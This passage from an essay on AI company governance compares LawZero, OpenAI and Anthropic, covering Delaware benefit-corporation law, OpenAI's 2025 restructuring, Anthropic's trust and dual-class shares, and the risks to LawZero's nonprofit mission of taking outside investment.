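Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in its charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. It also protects decisions by informed directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved them. A board could therefore probably defend either releasing a profitable but risky model or holding it back.

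The law sets no limit on returns, because it covers how directors make decisions, not how the company divides its profits. If the US$10 million in the earlier example grew to US$3 billion, the investor would keep all of it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under Delaware's statute, they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth US$2 million if that is less, so listing can make suing much easier. Anthropic was worth US$965 billion in its May 2026 funding round (Anthropic, 2026), when 2% would have cost about US$19 billion. Its shares began trading in November, so shareholders who together hold US$2 million of them can now sue.

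Shareholders may never want to enforce the mission, since they seldom have a reason to sue for lower profits. When Not For Private Gain wrote its letter in May 2025, no reported case had enforced a Delaware company's public benefit through a shareholder suit, although the law was more than ten years old. People harmed by an AI model might have more reason to invoke the mission, but they could not sue to enforce it unless they owned enough shares.

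### OpenAI since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and a warrant to acquire more later. Stokel-Walker still put the stake at 26% in November 2026.

The Foundation owns only 26% of the company but controls it because it can appoint and remove every director, a power that OpenAI confirmed in an agreement with California's attorney general. Under the same agreement, the Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general announced a further term that requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. The Not For Private Gain letter had warned that even directors chosen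 by a nonprofit would have to weigh profit against the mission. The term partly meets that objection, but directors must still weigh the two on other questions.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions to this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends company board meetings without a vote. But Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in.

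In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, law professors Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a nonprofit to control a company. It may want the company to pursue a social mission, as OpenAI's nonprofit did from 2019, or it may want income for its charitable work, as the foundations that own Rolex and Novo Nordisk do. Eldar and Ørberg think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring moved it towards the income model, because the Foundation now plans to spend profits on causes such as disease research. They seem right about the money, but the Foundation can also halt a product release, so its role still goes beyond collecting income.

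### Anthropic's trust and founders

Former OpenAI employees concerned about safety founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes both this version and the one in the 2021 charter, which ended with humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". The change looks harmless, but it shows that companies can rewrite their purposes too.

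Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to the standard form. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single special share that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven), according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share offering. In late October the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and one post was empty. Trustees elect their own successors, although Anthropic's founders helped select the first ones.

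*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a planned model was dangerous, they could advise against it or replace directors, but they could not block the release themselves. They also need to keep their board seats filled. In early October the trust had chosen only three of its four directors, which left the board split evenly between its choices and everyone else's. The chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

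With the offering, the seven co-founders gained their own special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Public shareholders together have at most 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes follow the split among the public shares. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

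Even then, investors could not take over the board quickly. Directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust's share has no expiry date.

In 2023, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to the trust's outside lawyers in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Shortly before the offering, loops found no such override in Anthropic's charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. Public shareholders now have too few votes to force a change while the founders' share exists. But the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files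 Its S-1* (2026). Employees have a separate class of shares that votes only on limited matters.

The trust is therefore better protected from outside investors than from the people who run and staff Anthropic. Needing the employees' agreement does constrain the founders, but in a crisis that agreement might not be hard to get, given that OpenAI's employees sided with Altman.

### The three structures compared

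| | LawZero | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | None | The OpenAI Foundation (26%), other investors and employees | Founders, employees, business partners such as Google and Amazon, and public shareholders |
| Limit on returns | It may not distribute profits | None since October 2025; a cap on investors' returns before that | None |
| Who appoints the board | Its members, whose names are not public | The OpenAI Foundation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' share normally decides the other three |
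| Enforceable purpose | Members can ask a court to enforce the articles, if LawZero is a federal corporation | Large shareholders can sue; attorneys general supervise the Foundation | Shareholders with US$2 million of shares can sue |
| Access to capital | Donations, government funding, loans and sales | Investors, loans and sales | Investors, including the stock market, loans and sales |

Of the three, LawZero has by far the strictest rule on profits. It is weaker on board appointments, because the public can find out who controls OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards but not who controls LawZero's.

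### Could LawZero follow OpenAI's path?

OpenAI also began as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. It had a for-profit subsidiary within four years, and within ten it had dropped the limit on investors' returns. This history is the best reason to doubt that LawZero's legal form will keep it from becoming a commercial company, and nothing in that form clearly rules out the same changes.

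LawZero's board could probably set up a subsidiary with outside investors and license Scientist AI to it without the members' approval, unless the articles or by-laws require a vote. Federal law requires members to approve a sale of substantially all the assets, but a series of licences might never amount to such a sale. The investors could then collect their share of the subsidiary's profits.

LawZero could also face weaker outside supervision than OpenAI did. OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure, and they obtained real concessions. If LawZero is a registered charity, the Canada Revenue Agency could penalise it for giving private investors valuable assets too cheaply. If it is not a charity, Canada and Germany may be the only outsiders with much influence. As a condition of funding, they could require LawZero to get their approval before any transfer of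 its technology. But they also want strong domestic AI companies, so they might welcome a commercial spin-off.

A subsidiary wholly owned by LawZero would not repeat OpenAI's situation. If it sold safety software, its profits could pay for research and reduce LawZero's dependence on governments. Eldar and Ørberg argue that the law should focus less on a nonprofit's independence from its founders or donors and more on its independence from investors in its subsidiary. By that reasoning, the dangerous step for LawZero would be the first sale of the subsidiary's shares to outsiders. Those investors would earn more if Scientist AI blocked fewer of its customers' agents, and LawZero would have to resist them while relying on their money.

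LawZero has less reason to take that step than OpenAI had in 2019. If both governments pay in full, its disclosed funding will be about US$260 million, twice what OpenAI's nonprofit received in donations. Its employees own no shares that would gain value from a conversion. Bengio founded it because he distrusts commercial incentives in AI, though his intentions would not bind a later board.

LawZero's articles could require a very large majority of members to approve any outside investment, or give a veto to a class of members independent of management. The veto would resemble the share held by Anthropic's trust, except that its holders could block a specific transaction instead of having to replace the directors who proposed it. There is no public sign that LawZero has such a rule.

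### The case for investors' capital

Defenders of the labs' structures can reply that frontier research costs more than donors and governments will pay. Anthropic received US$91.6 billion from its public offering in November and another US$26.0 billion from private share sales to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies. The total of US$117.6 billion is roughly 450 times LawZero's disclosed funding, even if both governments pay in full. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about US$800 billion.

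Anthropic also raised this money without giving investors control. The seven companies in the private sale received shares with almost no voting rights, and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. This suggests that a company can take investors' money without taking their orders. But a company with US$800 billion of commitments needs enormous revenue whoever controls it, which gives its directors a strong reason to keep releasing products.

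How well the reply applies to LawZero depends on what LawZero has to build. It can test its ideas on smaller systems for far less than US$100 billion. But Bengio told the Guardian at the launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so Scientist AI may eventually need training on the same scale as frontier models. He hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade donors, governments or the labs to pay for that training. If the labs did, LawZero could remain a small nonprofit whose methods others use. If nobody did, LawZero would face much the same choice as OpenAI in 2019.

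The law professors Hwang and Lund are more optimistic about organisations without ordinary owners. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, they argue that a clear purpose can partly replace shareholder oversight by guiding managers and motivating staff. The usual worry is that managers will become wasteful or self-serving without shareholders watching them. Hwang and Lund point to successful businesses under nonprofit control, such as Carlsberg and the Guardian, and to research showing that about 0.9% of for-profit American hospitals close each year, compared with 0.2% of nonprofit ones.

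Hospitals are very different from AI laboratories, and staying open is easier than raising billions. Hwang and Lund are also writing about organisations that get most of their income from sales, which LawZero does not yet do. They include Anthropic as an example because its trust controls the board, but that description was more accurate before the founders received their 50.1% of the general vote.

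An older theory by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann suits LawZero better. He argued that buyers who cannot judge the quality of a service have a reason to prefer a nonprofit, because its managers cannot pay themselves the profits from cutting corners. A company that buys a guardrail for its AI agents is in this position. It can see how often the guardrail blocks an action but cannot easily tell whether it would catch a rare disaster. LawZero's nonprofit form could reassure such a customer, but less so if outside investors owned part of the company selling the guardrail.
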